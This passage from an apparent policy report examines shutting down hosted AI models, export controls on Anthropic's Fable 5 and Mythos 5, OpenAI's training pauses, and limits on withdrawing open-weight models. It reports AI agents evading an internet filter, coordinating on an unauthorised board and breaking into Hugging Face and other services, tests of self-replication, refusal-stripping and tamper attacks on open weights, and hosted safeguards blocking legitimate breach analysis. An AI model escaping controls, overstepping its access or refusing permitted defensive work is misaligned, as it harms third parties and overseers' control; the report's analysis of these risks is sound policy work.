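Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the answer depends on what the controlled item is. The model's weights fit the law best, but users never receive them. A control on the weights alone would therefore apply to foreign employees with access to the file, but not to ordinary customers. The model's answers might also count, because the law's definition of "technology" includes information needed to develop or use other controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. But Lutnick's order covered the models as a whole and didn't specify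 any particular kind of answer.

The government's position looks weakest on remote access itself. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions are still on its website, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if the law already covered it.

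The government would probably reply that access can amount to a transfer. A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing hosted models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs. By the same reasoning, the chance that someone will distil a hosted model shouldn't make every use of it a release.

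Lutnick also applied the licence requirement to foreigners from every country, although one of the two provisions he cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and Commerce had never used it on a commercially available AI model.

No court has settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that used Fable 5, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. If a court ruled that remote access falls outside export law, the government would lose the quick route Lutnick used and might have to wait for Congress to provide another. He used an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation.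 Kessler said such a letter also doesn't need the sign-off from other departments that a licence application does.

### What the suspension cost

Legion's software team included Canadians working from Canada, who could not have used Fable 5 even if Anthropic had kept it running for Americans. Legion claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion made that claim as a plaintiff, and Claude Opus 4.8 was still available as a substitute. But switching models can take real work. Greenberg Traurig advised companies that had built Fable 5 into their products to check contracts, data rules and validation procedures before sending the same work to another model.

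The order also cut off people working on security. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access while it was evaluating the two models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Even with the suspension over, the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

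Most of the damage stopped when access returned. But the models had been available for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on them. Withdrawing a model after a year of use would be much harder.

### Halts that OpenAI chose

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, halted some of its own work later in the year without a government order. The first halt came after it discovered in July that its agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, and OpenAI paused the part that prepares models for deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Six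 days later, OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

The September halt was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had also said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. Under that wording, weaker models could keep running, and the most capable ones could still be used to produce only text. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI gave no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

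Then, on 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This was the easiest kind of halt because the public was not yet using the model.

OpenAI could target these halts more precisely than Lutnick could target his, because it knew which runs and models were causing concern. It also decided for itself what to stop and when to resume, and outsiders have little evidence beyond its own statements that it kept to the pause.

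### What switching off does not undo

If someone steals a hosted model's weights, switching off the original doesn't stop the stolen copy, even if a government orders the developer to do it. The stolen copy would also be less restricted. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, run separately from Fable 5, so a thief who took only the model's weights would not get the classifiers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, identified 38 distinct kinds of attack that could lead to theft of a model's weights.

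A model can also do damage elsewhere before anyone turns it off. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with about 1,200 agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the outside world. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

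METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. They were still on the internet unchecked for four days and used exposed logins to break into at least four publicly available services, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026).

The attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI only worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Presumably OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any point, since it was running them, but it didn't know they were carrying out an attack. Anthropic took even longer to find a similar problem. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. The Anadolu Agency reported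 that a malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. Shutting down the model would not have removed the package from those systems.

A model would be hardest to switch off if it had copied itself to computers its developer doesn't control. In *RepliBench* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute broke this down into the abilities a model would need, such as obtaining computing power and keeping itself running, and tested five models on them. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on the hardest versions of 9 of the 20. The institute concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of replicating itself at that time, but that models were improving quickly. Its later *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) put success rates on such tests at about 60% in 2025, up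 from about 5% in 2023.

These tests covered separate steps in controlled settings. Completing all of the steps in the real world, while people tried to stop the model, would be much harder. A copy would also need chips to run on. If it rented them, the cloud company could close the account, but only if the company noticed.

### The slow steps

Switching the models off was quick in June, but noticing a problem took longer in several of these cases, and the first warning often came from outside the company. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak even though Anthropic, government testers and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved.

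An executive order of 2 June 2026 is meant to bring some of this checking forward through a voluntary scheme in which developers can show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. This should catch some problems, but it may come too late for accidents like the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test inside OpenAI.

How precisely a developer can cut off access depends on what it knows about its users. Mythos 5 could return early because it had few customers and the government could list them by name. Fable 5 had a large public user base whose nationalities were unknown, so it could only return for everyone at once. A developer that verified its users' identities in advance could obey a narrower order, but its users would lose some privacy. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, puts more of the blame on the government,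 which has no standard process for judging such risks and no proportionate remedies for them.

Officials could threaten Anthropic with penalties, but only Anthropic's staff could disable its models selectively. They declined a government request to do so, then complied within hours of a government order. If a company ignored an order, the government could turn to its compute suppliers, which for Anthropic include Amazon, to cut off its access. Nobody has tried this with a frontier developer. It would probably take down the company's other models as well, and it would not affect copies of the weights on anyone else's machines.

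## Can a model be withdrawn once its weights are public?

Anthropic could disable Fable 5 within hours because it controlled every machine the model ran on. A developer that has published a model's weights can only hope that the safeguards trained into them will hold, or that few people have the hardware to run the model.

### Why a recall fails

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights in August 2025, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. By their count, people download the model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

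Suppose a developer publishes a model on Monday and learns on Friday that it is dangerous. The developer can take down the download page, but everyone who downloaded the model that week still has a copy that works as well as the original. Some of them will have posted it elsewhere, perhaps under another name, after retraining it for a particular job or shrinking it to run on cheaper machines. Someone would have to find each of these versions and persuade the sites hosting them, often in different countries, to remove them.

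Private copies are harder to deal with. The model doesn't need to contact its developer to run, and the computer running it may not be online, so the developer has no account to close and no record of what the user asked. In 2026 Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If those people had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would probably never have known.

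The developer could also try to enforce the licence, which may forbid harmful uses. But it would need to know who was breaking the licence and be able to sue them where they live, and the threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to deter a person planning an attack. Some licences give the developer almost nothing to enforce. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model under the MIT licence in June 2026, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. That licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work.

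Finally, the developer could publish a corrected version. Careful companies would install it, but anyone who wanted the dangerous ability would keep the old file. By contrast, the new classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5 applied to every user, including the ones it was meant to stop.

Taking down the file still does some good. Casper and colleagues accept that a model can become much less accessible when companies stop offering it, and a casual user who can't find it on a familiar site may give up. The worked example above assumed that publishing a dangerous model does the full 60 in harm. If a takedown prevents a tenth of that harm, open release is worth 3.6 rather than 3, and withdrawing a hosted model has to work 44% of the time, rather than 33%, for hosting to be the better choice.

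Some customers want a model that nobody can withdraw. At the G7 summit in June 2026, France's President Macron warned that if the United States could cut off access to its models overnight, this would harm American AI companies as well as the economies that build on those models. According to National Law Review, customers can download the leading Chinese models and host them anywhere.

### Do safeguards survive release?

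Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without separate filters such as Anthropic's classifiers. Further training can also remove the refusals a developer trained into the model. Altered models are easy to find. CBS News reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 under a search term for versions with their refusals removed.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train models whose safeguards survive later changes, a property called tamper resistance. They often measure it by how many steps of further training the safeguards withstand, where each step is one small adjustment to the weights. People who propose a new defence often report that it withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

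*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a common test for comparing such claims. The team tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, each with up to about 8 billion weights. Five of the models were versions of a single Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering. For each pairing of model and attack, the team searched 40 combinations of settings for the most damaging one.

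The researchers scored the tampered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. They counted an attack only if the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by no more than 10%, since a model that complies with every request but has lost most of its knowledge is less of a threat. All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74. Preliminary trials on models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights gave similar results, so larger models don't seem to be safer.

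The most effective of the five hardened models used a method called TAR, which simulates attacks during training. TAR lowered the worst-case harm score by 0.12. But even before any tampering, the model scored only about 0.18 on general knowledge, compared with about 0.45 for the unhardened version. Some of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, but most of it came from wrong answers. Few developers would release a model after such a large drop in performance.

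The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack. One of them, with its settings tuned for the purpose, reduced a model's harm score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence would not stop someone willing to try 40 times, but it could help against accidents, because Hossain and colleagues also found that training a model for harmless purposes can weaken its refusals.

### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

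The defences in TamperBench are meant to stop a model from using what it has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning dangerous things in the first place. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on all the data, and for others they first removed documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon.

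A simple program searched each document for terms on a blocklist, cleared the more than 90% that contained too few of these terms, and flagged the rest. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the main training data. In the less strict version, a small AI classifier checked some of the flagged documents and restored those that looked harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training, so compute isn't much of an obstacle.

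The team tested the models on fairly harmless biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects. The team then trained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance to this training, lasting more than ten times as long as models with earlier defences.

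That is a large improvement, but an attacker would still need little computing time. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $190 at the cloud price used earlier of $5.60 an hour per chip. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material may be harder to get than compute. The documents and questions they used had cost their creators more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. Nobody has yet worked out how much protection this difficulty gives.

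A filtered model can also use dangerous information it is given. When the team supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the questions. An attacker could get the same effect by connecting the model to a search engine. A second defence, added after training, helped against this, but nothing the team tried withstood further training combined with supplied documents. However, someone who can already find the right documents may not gain much from the model.

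It is also unclear how well the method works for other models and other dangers. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. Halving some of the data is much milder than removing all of it, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

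Filtering training data seems to work better for keeping scientific knowledge out of a model than for preventing tendencies such as abusiveness, which a model can pick up from almost any large collection of text. Hacking knowledge may be particularly hard to filter, because defenders need much of it too.

### OpenAI's test before it released gpt-oss

Safeguards may not last, so a developer needs to know what its model could do without them. Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, studied this before the company published gpt-oss-120b. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, could collect specialised training data and could spend at least a million dollars on compute, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

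The researchers acted as attackers and trained the model to stop refusing requests. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cyberattacks, with the same training methods that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. For biology, they also trained it to search the web.

They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's hosted model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" capability threshold in its internal safety rules. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the altered gpt-oss was no better than o3, it was probably below the threshold too.

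On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse than o3 on the other three. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. The model already complied with requests in these tests, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints.

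OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model had not reached High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not significantly advance them. They say this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

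The decision looks reasonable on this evidence. The team didn't give the other open-weight models the same extra training, so it probably underestimated them and made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

Still, OpenAI was testing its own model against a threshold it had set itself, and it could test only the methods available in 2025. People will be able to apply better methods to the same weights for years, and researchers have already found that a little extra training and longer reasoning can raise a model's abilities well above its advertised level. A developer that hosts its model can repeat the test when methods improve and withdraw the model if it fails, but OpenAI could no longer withdraw gpt-oss once it had published the weights.

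Comparing each new model with those already available can also miss a gradual increase in risk. If every release is only slightly more capable than the last, a series of them could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and therefore want developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

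### How many chips does a published model need?

A large model's weights may be free to download, but running them requires expensive hardware. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. According to Yotta Labs (2026), which sells computing services, the published model has 2.8 trillion weights in a 1.56-terabyte file.

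The size of the file depends on how many bits the developer uses to store each weight:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

At 16 bits per weight, K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes. At 4 bits it would take up 1.4 terabytes. The actual file is slightly larger than that because some parts use more than 4 bits. The chips also need room for the text they are working on, so Yotta Labs recommends about 2 terabytes of memory or more. Dividing by the memory of one chip gives the number of chips:

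| Memory per chip | Chips needed to hold the file | Chips needed for 2 terabytes | Chips in whole eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 GB (Nvidia H100) | 20 | 25 | 32 |
| 192 GB (Nvidia B200) | 9 | 11 | 16 |
| 288 GB (Nvidia B300) | 6 | 7 | 8 |

One server with eight of the largest chips is therefore enough. Many teams can't afford to buy one, but *Kimi K3*, a guide from the chip-rental company Vast.ai, notes that they can rent one. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for a commercial service.

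Even 64 chips, at 1.4 kilowatts each, would draw only about 90 kilowatts, compared with 51 megawatts for the 37,000 chips in the training example above. Inspectors looking for large buildings and grid connections would not find 64 chips.

K3 needs too much hardware to run on ordinary home computers, but that won't stop a company, a government or a reasonably well-funded criminal group. The hardware requirement does more to limit how many copies someone can run. Running thousands at once would take many more chips, and a supplier would be more likely to notice the order.

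Compression can reduce the hardware needed to run K3 a little further. Storing each weight in 2 bits would shrink the model to about 0.7 terabytes, which would fit on nine H100s or three of the 288 GB chips before allowing for working memory, but it would probably lose some of its ability. Moonshot has already compressed the weights from 16 bits to about 4, so there isn't much left to gain from further compression.

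Smaller successors are likely to matter more. At 4 bits per weight, the 120 billion weights of gpt-oss-120b take up about 60 GB and fit on a single H100. Yet after extra training by OpenAI, the model roughly matched o3, then one of the most capable hosted models, on SecureBio's biology tests. Developers can make small models more capable through better training methods and distillation from larger models. Wallace and colleagues warn that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models could reach High capability.

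Open models are close behind hosted ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July it found GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. If those gaps persist, permanently withdrawing a hosted model would keep its abilities out of reach for well under a year.

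### Who can still restrict a published model

Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot shut it down, but other companies still store the file, run the model for customers or rent out chips. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can delete a file, but they already struggle to identify models that break their rules among the huge number they host. Casper and colleagues describe some techniques that could help. A developer can build a hidden identifying mark into the weights, and researchers can sometimes tell from a model's weights alone which earlier model it was derived from. These techniques would help a platform recognise a renamed copy, but they wouldn't help anyone find copies shared privately.

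Governments may do better to intervene with the companies that run open-weight models for paying customers. Few people have a server that can run K3, so most of its users presumably reach it through such a company. A government could order the companies within its jurisdiction to stop offering a model, which would cut off many users quickly, somewhat as the June order did with Fable 5. But foreign companies could keep offering the model, and anyone with a private copy and enough chips could keep running it, so the order would mostly affect law-abiding customers.

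Lawfare reported in September 2026 that the Trump administration had considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The administration was also considering sanctions and adding Moonshot to the Entity List, which would restrict what the company can import. The listing might slow Moonshot's next model, but it would not affect existing copies of K3. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have warned against broad restrictions on open models.

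Chip-rental companies can close accounts too, but one eight-chip server is a small order, and the company can't tell from it which model the customer will run. To enforce a ban on a particular model, the company would have to inspect what its customers were doing, which would reduce their privacy.

A developer could keep more control by releasing only part of a model and keeping the rest on its own servers, where it could later switch that part off. This makes the model slower, and nobody knows how easily users of a large model could reconstruct the missing part. The developer could also tie the weights to particular secure chips, but this would require specialised hardware that many developers and users don't have. A third option is to publish the weights in encrypted form, so that users need the developer's help with every request. According to Casper and colleagues, this is practical only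 for models with tens of millions of weights, and K3 has tens of thousands of times as many.

It is much simpler to host a model first and publish the weights later if nothing goes wrong. Moonshot did this with K3, planning to publish the weights no more than eleven days after the hosted release. That might have been long enough to catch a problem like the Fable 5 jailbreak, but not one like the breaches during Anthropic's badly configured tests, which took months to discover.

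## Should the release of powerful model weights be restricted?

Nobody can recall a published model, so a government that wants to restrict one must either act before its release or pursue its users afterwards. Kimi K3 made this question urgent in Washington in July 2026. According to Anthropic, there were reports within days of its launch that some American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. By October, China was proposing to license the export of its most advanced models.

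### The case for restriction

When one developer publishes a model, everyone else has to live with the result, including governments that would have refused. As more developers hold dangerous models, it becomes more likely that one of them will publish by mistake. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. Suppose ten companies hold equally dangerous models, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its model is safe to publish. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The real figure would be lower, because companies use similar tests and would tend to make the same mistakes, but it would still be above 10%.

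A regulator can make the same mistake. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) points out that nobody can reliably measure dangerous capabilities, so regulators will misjudge some models, and an open model that wrongly passes will spread around the world.

Supporters of open models often reply that defenders get the same tools as attackers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that this is enough in biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly weaponize a virus with easily obtained materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute even if all went well. The balance is less clear in cybersecurity, because a defender who finds a flaw first can often fix it within days.

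### The case for openness

Microsoft and other American companies made the opposite case in a joint letter on 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They accept that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models can fail too, in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With open weights, many independent researchers can look for flaws in a model and work on safeguards.

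Hugging Face gave them a good example that same month. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face asked leading hosted models to help analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. The company completed the analysis by running GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own servers. Daily Sabah's *Who controls intelligence?* (2026) cites Nvidia as saying that the model analysed more than 17,000 actions.

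This shows that a defender can urgently need a model that won't refuse. It's weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models, because GLM-5.2 was several months behind the frontier and still did the work. Developers could also approve defenders in advance to use hosted models, as Anthropic did with the trusted partners who used Mythos 5. However, a company under attack may not have been approved, and may not want to send details of the breach to an outside supplier.

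A hospital or ministry that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send its records to anyone else, which protects privacy in quieter times as well. But it needs the hardware and staff to run the model securely, and many institutions lack them.

Open models are also cheap. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report from November which found that American hosted models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. In August, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to the report, Airbnb said it could adapt open models to its needs far more freely than proprietary ones.

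Finally, a supplier can't cut off a model that a customer has already downloaded. The order against Fable 5 made this argument much more persuasive. Lawfare reports that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as free of export-control risk, and that Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models to control their own fate.

This independence has limits. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese open models uncritically only exchange one dependence for another. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) argues that Chinese companies give the weights away to sell the services around them. Customers can keep an old model indefinitely, but they still depend on the developer for new ones.

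Some of the concern about open models is about Chinese ones in particular. According to the Manhattan Institute, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American models. But OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted attempts to hijack agents built on it at least as well as every DeepSeek model did, so openness alone doesn't explain DeepSeek's poor results. There is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor in a model, though users have no good way to rule one out.

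### The marginal-risk test

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) suggests weighing these arguments for a particular release by looking at its marginal risk, which is the harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do with closed models and older tools such as web search.

Their test has six steps. The analyst names a specific threat, such as phishing emails, estimates how serious it is without open models, and assesses how well existing defences, such as spam filters, deal with it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, asks how hard it would be to defend against the increase, and states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

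When Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to earlier studies, they found too little evidence to say how much open models added to the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons. Many who warned about biological weapons, for instance, had not checked whether a search engine would have helped as much. Models have become far more capable since 2024, so the test may now produce different results, but its questions are still the right ones. Without this kind of comparison, a regulator could ban a model for providing information that is already available in libraries.

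The result depends heavily on what the analyst counts as already available. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one supplier controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. The question is sensible, but ease of use matters. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group, so an open model of equal ability would greatly expand what people outside that group can do, even though it would not advance what AI can do. The fair comparison for an open model is what an attacker can get from a hosted one despite its safeguards and the risk of losing the account.

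The test can also miss the gradual build-up of risk that Wallace and colleagues warned about when they assessed gpt-oss. Suppose a regulator allows any model that raises the expected harm by no more than 5% over what is already available. Each release then raises the baseline against which the next is judged. If one model a month only just passes, the expected harm more than triples in two years, since 1.05^24 is about 3.2.

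The regulator could instead measure every release from the same starting point and limit the total increase. With a limit of 50% above the original level, eight of these releases would pass and the ninth would fail. The ninth developer could fairly complain that its model added only 5%, and that stopping it would leave the other eight in circulation. Its complaint would be stronger if a foreign company could publish a similar model the next day. A limit on the total works only if it applies to nearly everyone who could exceed it.

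### How far behind are open models?

The value of restricting a model's weights depends partly on how soon an open model of similar ability will appear anyway. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured this with an index that combines many tests. The gap on that index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

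The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at cyberattacks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the best open model on its cyber index. The two organisations used different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

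A model's abilities can differ widely between skills, which a single number doesn't show. Kimi K3 topped a well-known ranking for web design code within a day of its release. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks when the British and American institutes tested it together. The model was still better than GLM-5.2, and it helped the testers develop attacks without refusing.

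Public tests may also understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and finds that the gap is almost twice as large on the private tests. By that measure, a four-month gap would be nearly eight months. But the private tests may exaggerate the gap, because people often run them through outside hosting companies that may not serve the open models at full quality.

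If the true gap is four to eight months, a country acting alone can gain some time but can't keep a capability away from the public. A few months could be valuable in cybersecurity, because defenders could use a hosted model to find and fix flaws before attackers had an open model of the same ability. AISI warns that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A few months would help much less in biology if Amodei is right that defences take years.

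The effect of a restriction also depends on which country imposes it. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ban on publishing weights would have little effect unless an American company was about to publish something better. In the worked example above, hosting stops being worthwhile when someone else is more than about 64% likely to publish an equal model, even if withdrawal usually works. An American company with a model no better than Kimi K3 is already past that point. A Chinese restriction would have a larger effect, because the next-best open models would be weaker.

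### The dispute in the United States

Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell, IBM, Hugging Face and more than 20 other companies were the first to sign the July letter, according to CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute*. OpenAI signed a few days later, and Google and Amazon have also signed. The signatories want the government to avoid premature restrictions and to give startups and researchers more access to compute. Many of them have a commercial interest in this, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and cloud companies rent those chips out.

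Anthropic didn't sign. Amodei replied that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He said that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It would protect companies like his from competition, which he said was not his goal.

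Amodei proposed three other measures. He wants the United States to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and act against smuggling. He also wants it to stop companies from distilling American models on an industrial scale. Finally, he wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be required to pass safety tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He thinks the tests would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to some of them because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

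Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open-weight models would favour closed systems. Amodei's proposal applies the same requirement to both, but it might affect them very differently. A sensible tester would first remove an open model's refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because attackers will do the same. The tester would leave a hosted model's safeguards in place, so a hosted model could pass where an equally capable open model fails. This seems justified if the difference in risk is real, but it would give closed developers an advantage. They should also have to show that they can protect their weights from theft.

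The White House had not settled on a ban. Amodei wrote in July that the administration had moved towards testing models before release. But the June executive order made this testing voluntary, and Chinese companies that publish their weights have little reason to volunteer. CAISI has tested models such as Kimi K3 after their release, which helps users and defenders know what to expect but can't stop the release. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3.

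The congressional report in November recommended that the United States develop its own open-weight models as well as restrict China's. Uren thinks developing American models is the report's best idea, and finds the report vague about the security risks of Chinese ones. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* goes further and argues that the harm restrictions would do to innovation and liberty is the greater danger at present.

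The leading developers want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute has proposed that Congress grant it to those that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute admits that the models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, and that this range may be narrow. The schedule is also in some tension with the risk evaluation. Unless the evaluators could stop a release without the developer losing its exemption, everyone involved would have a reason to want the model to pass.

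### China's proposed export controls

Chinese leaders had been sending mixed signals about open models for months. On 8 July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. Nine days later, President Xi Jinping gave a speech that encouraged open source and also called for security and control. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) concluded that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness with security and control. He thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests might lead to restrictions, but doubted that fear of dissidents would, because the government already watches its internet closely.

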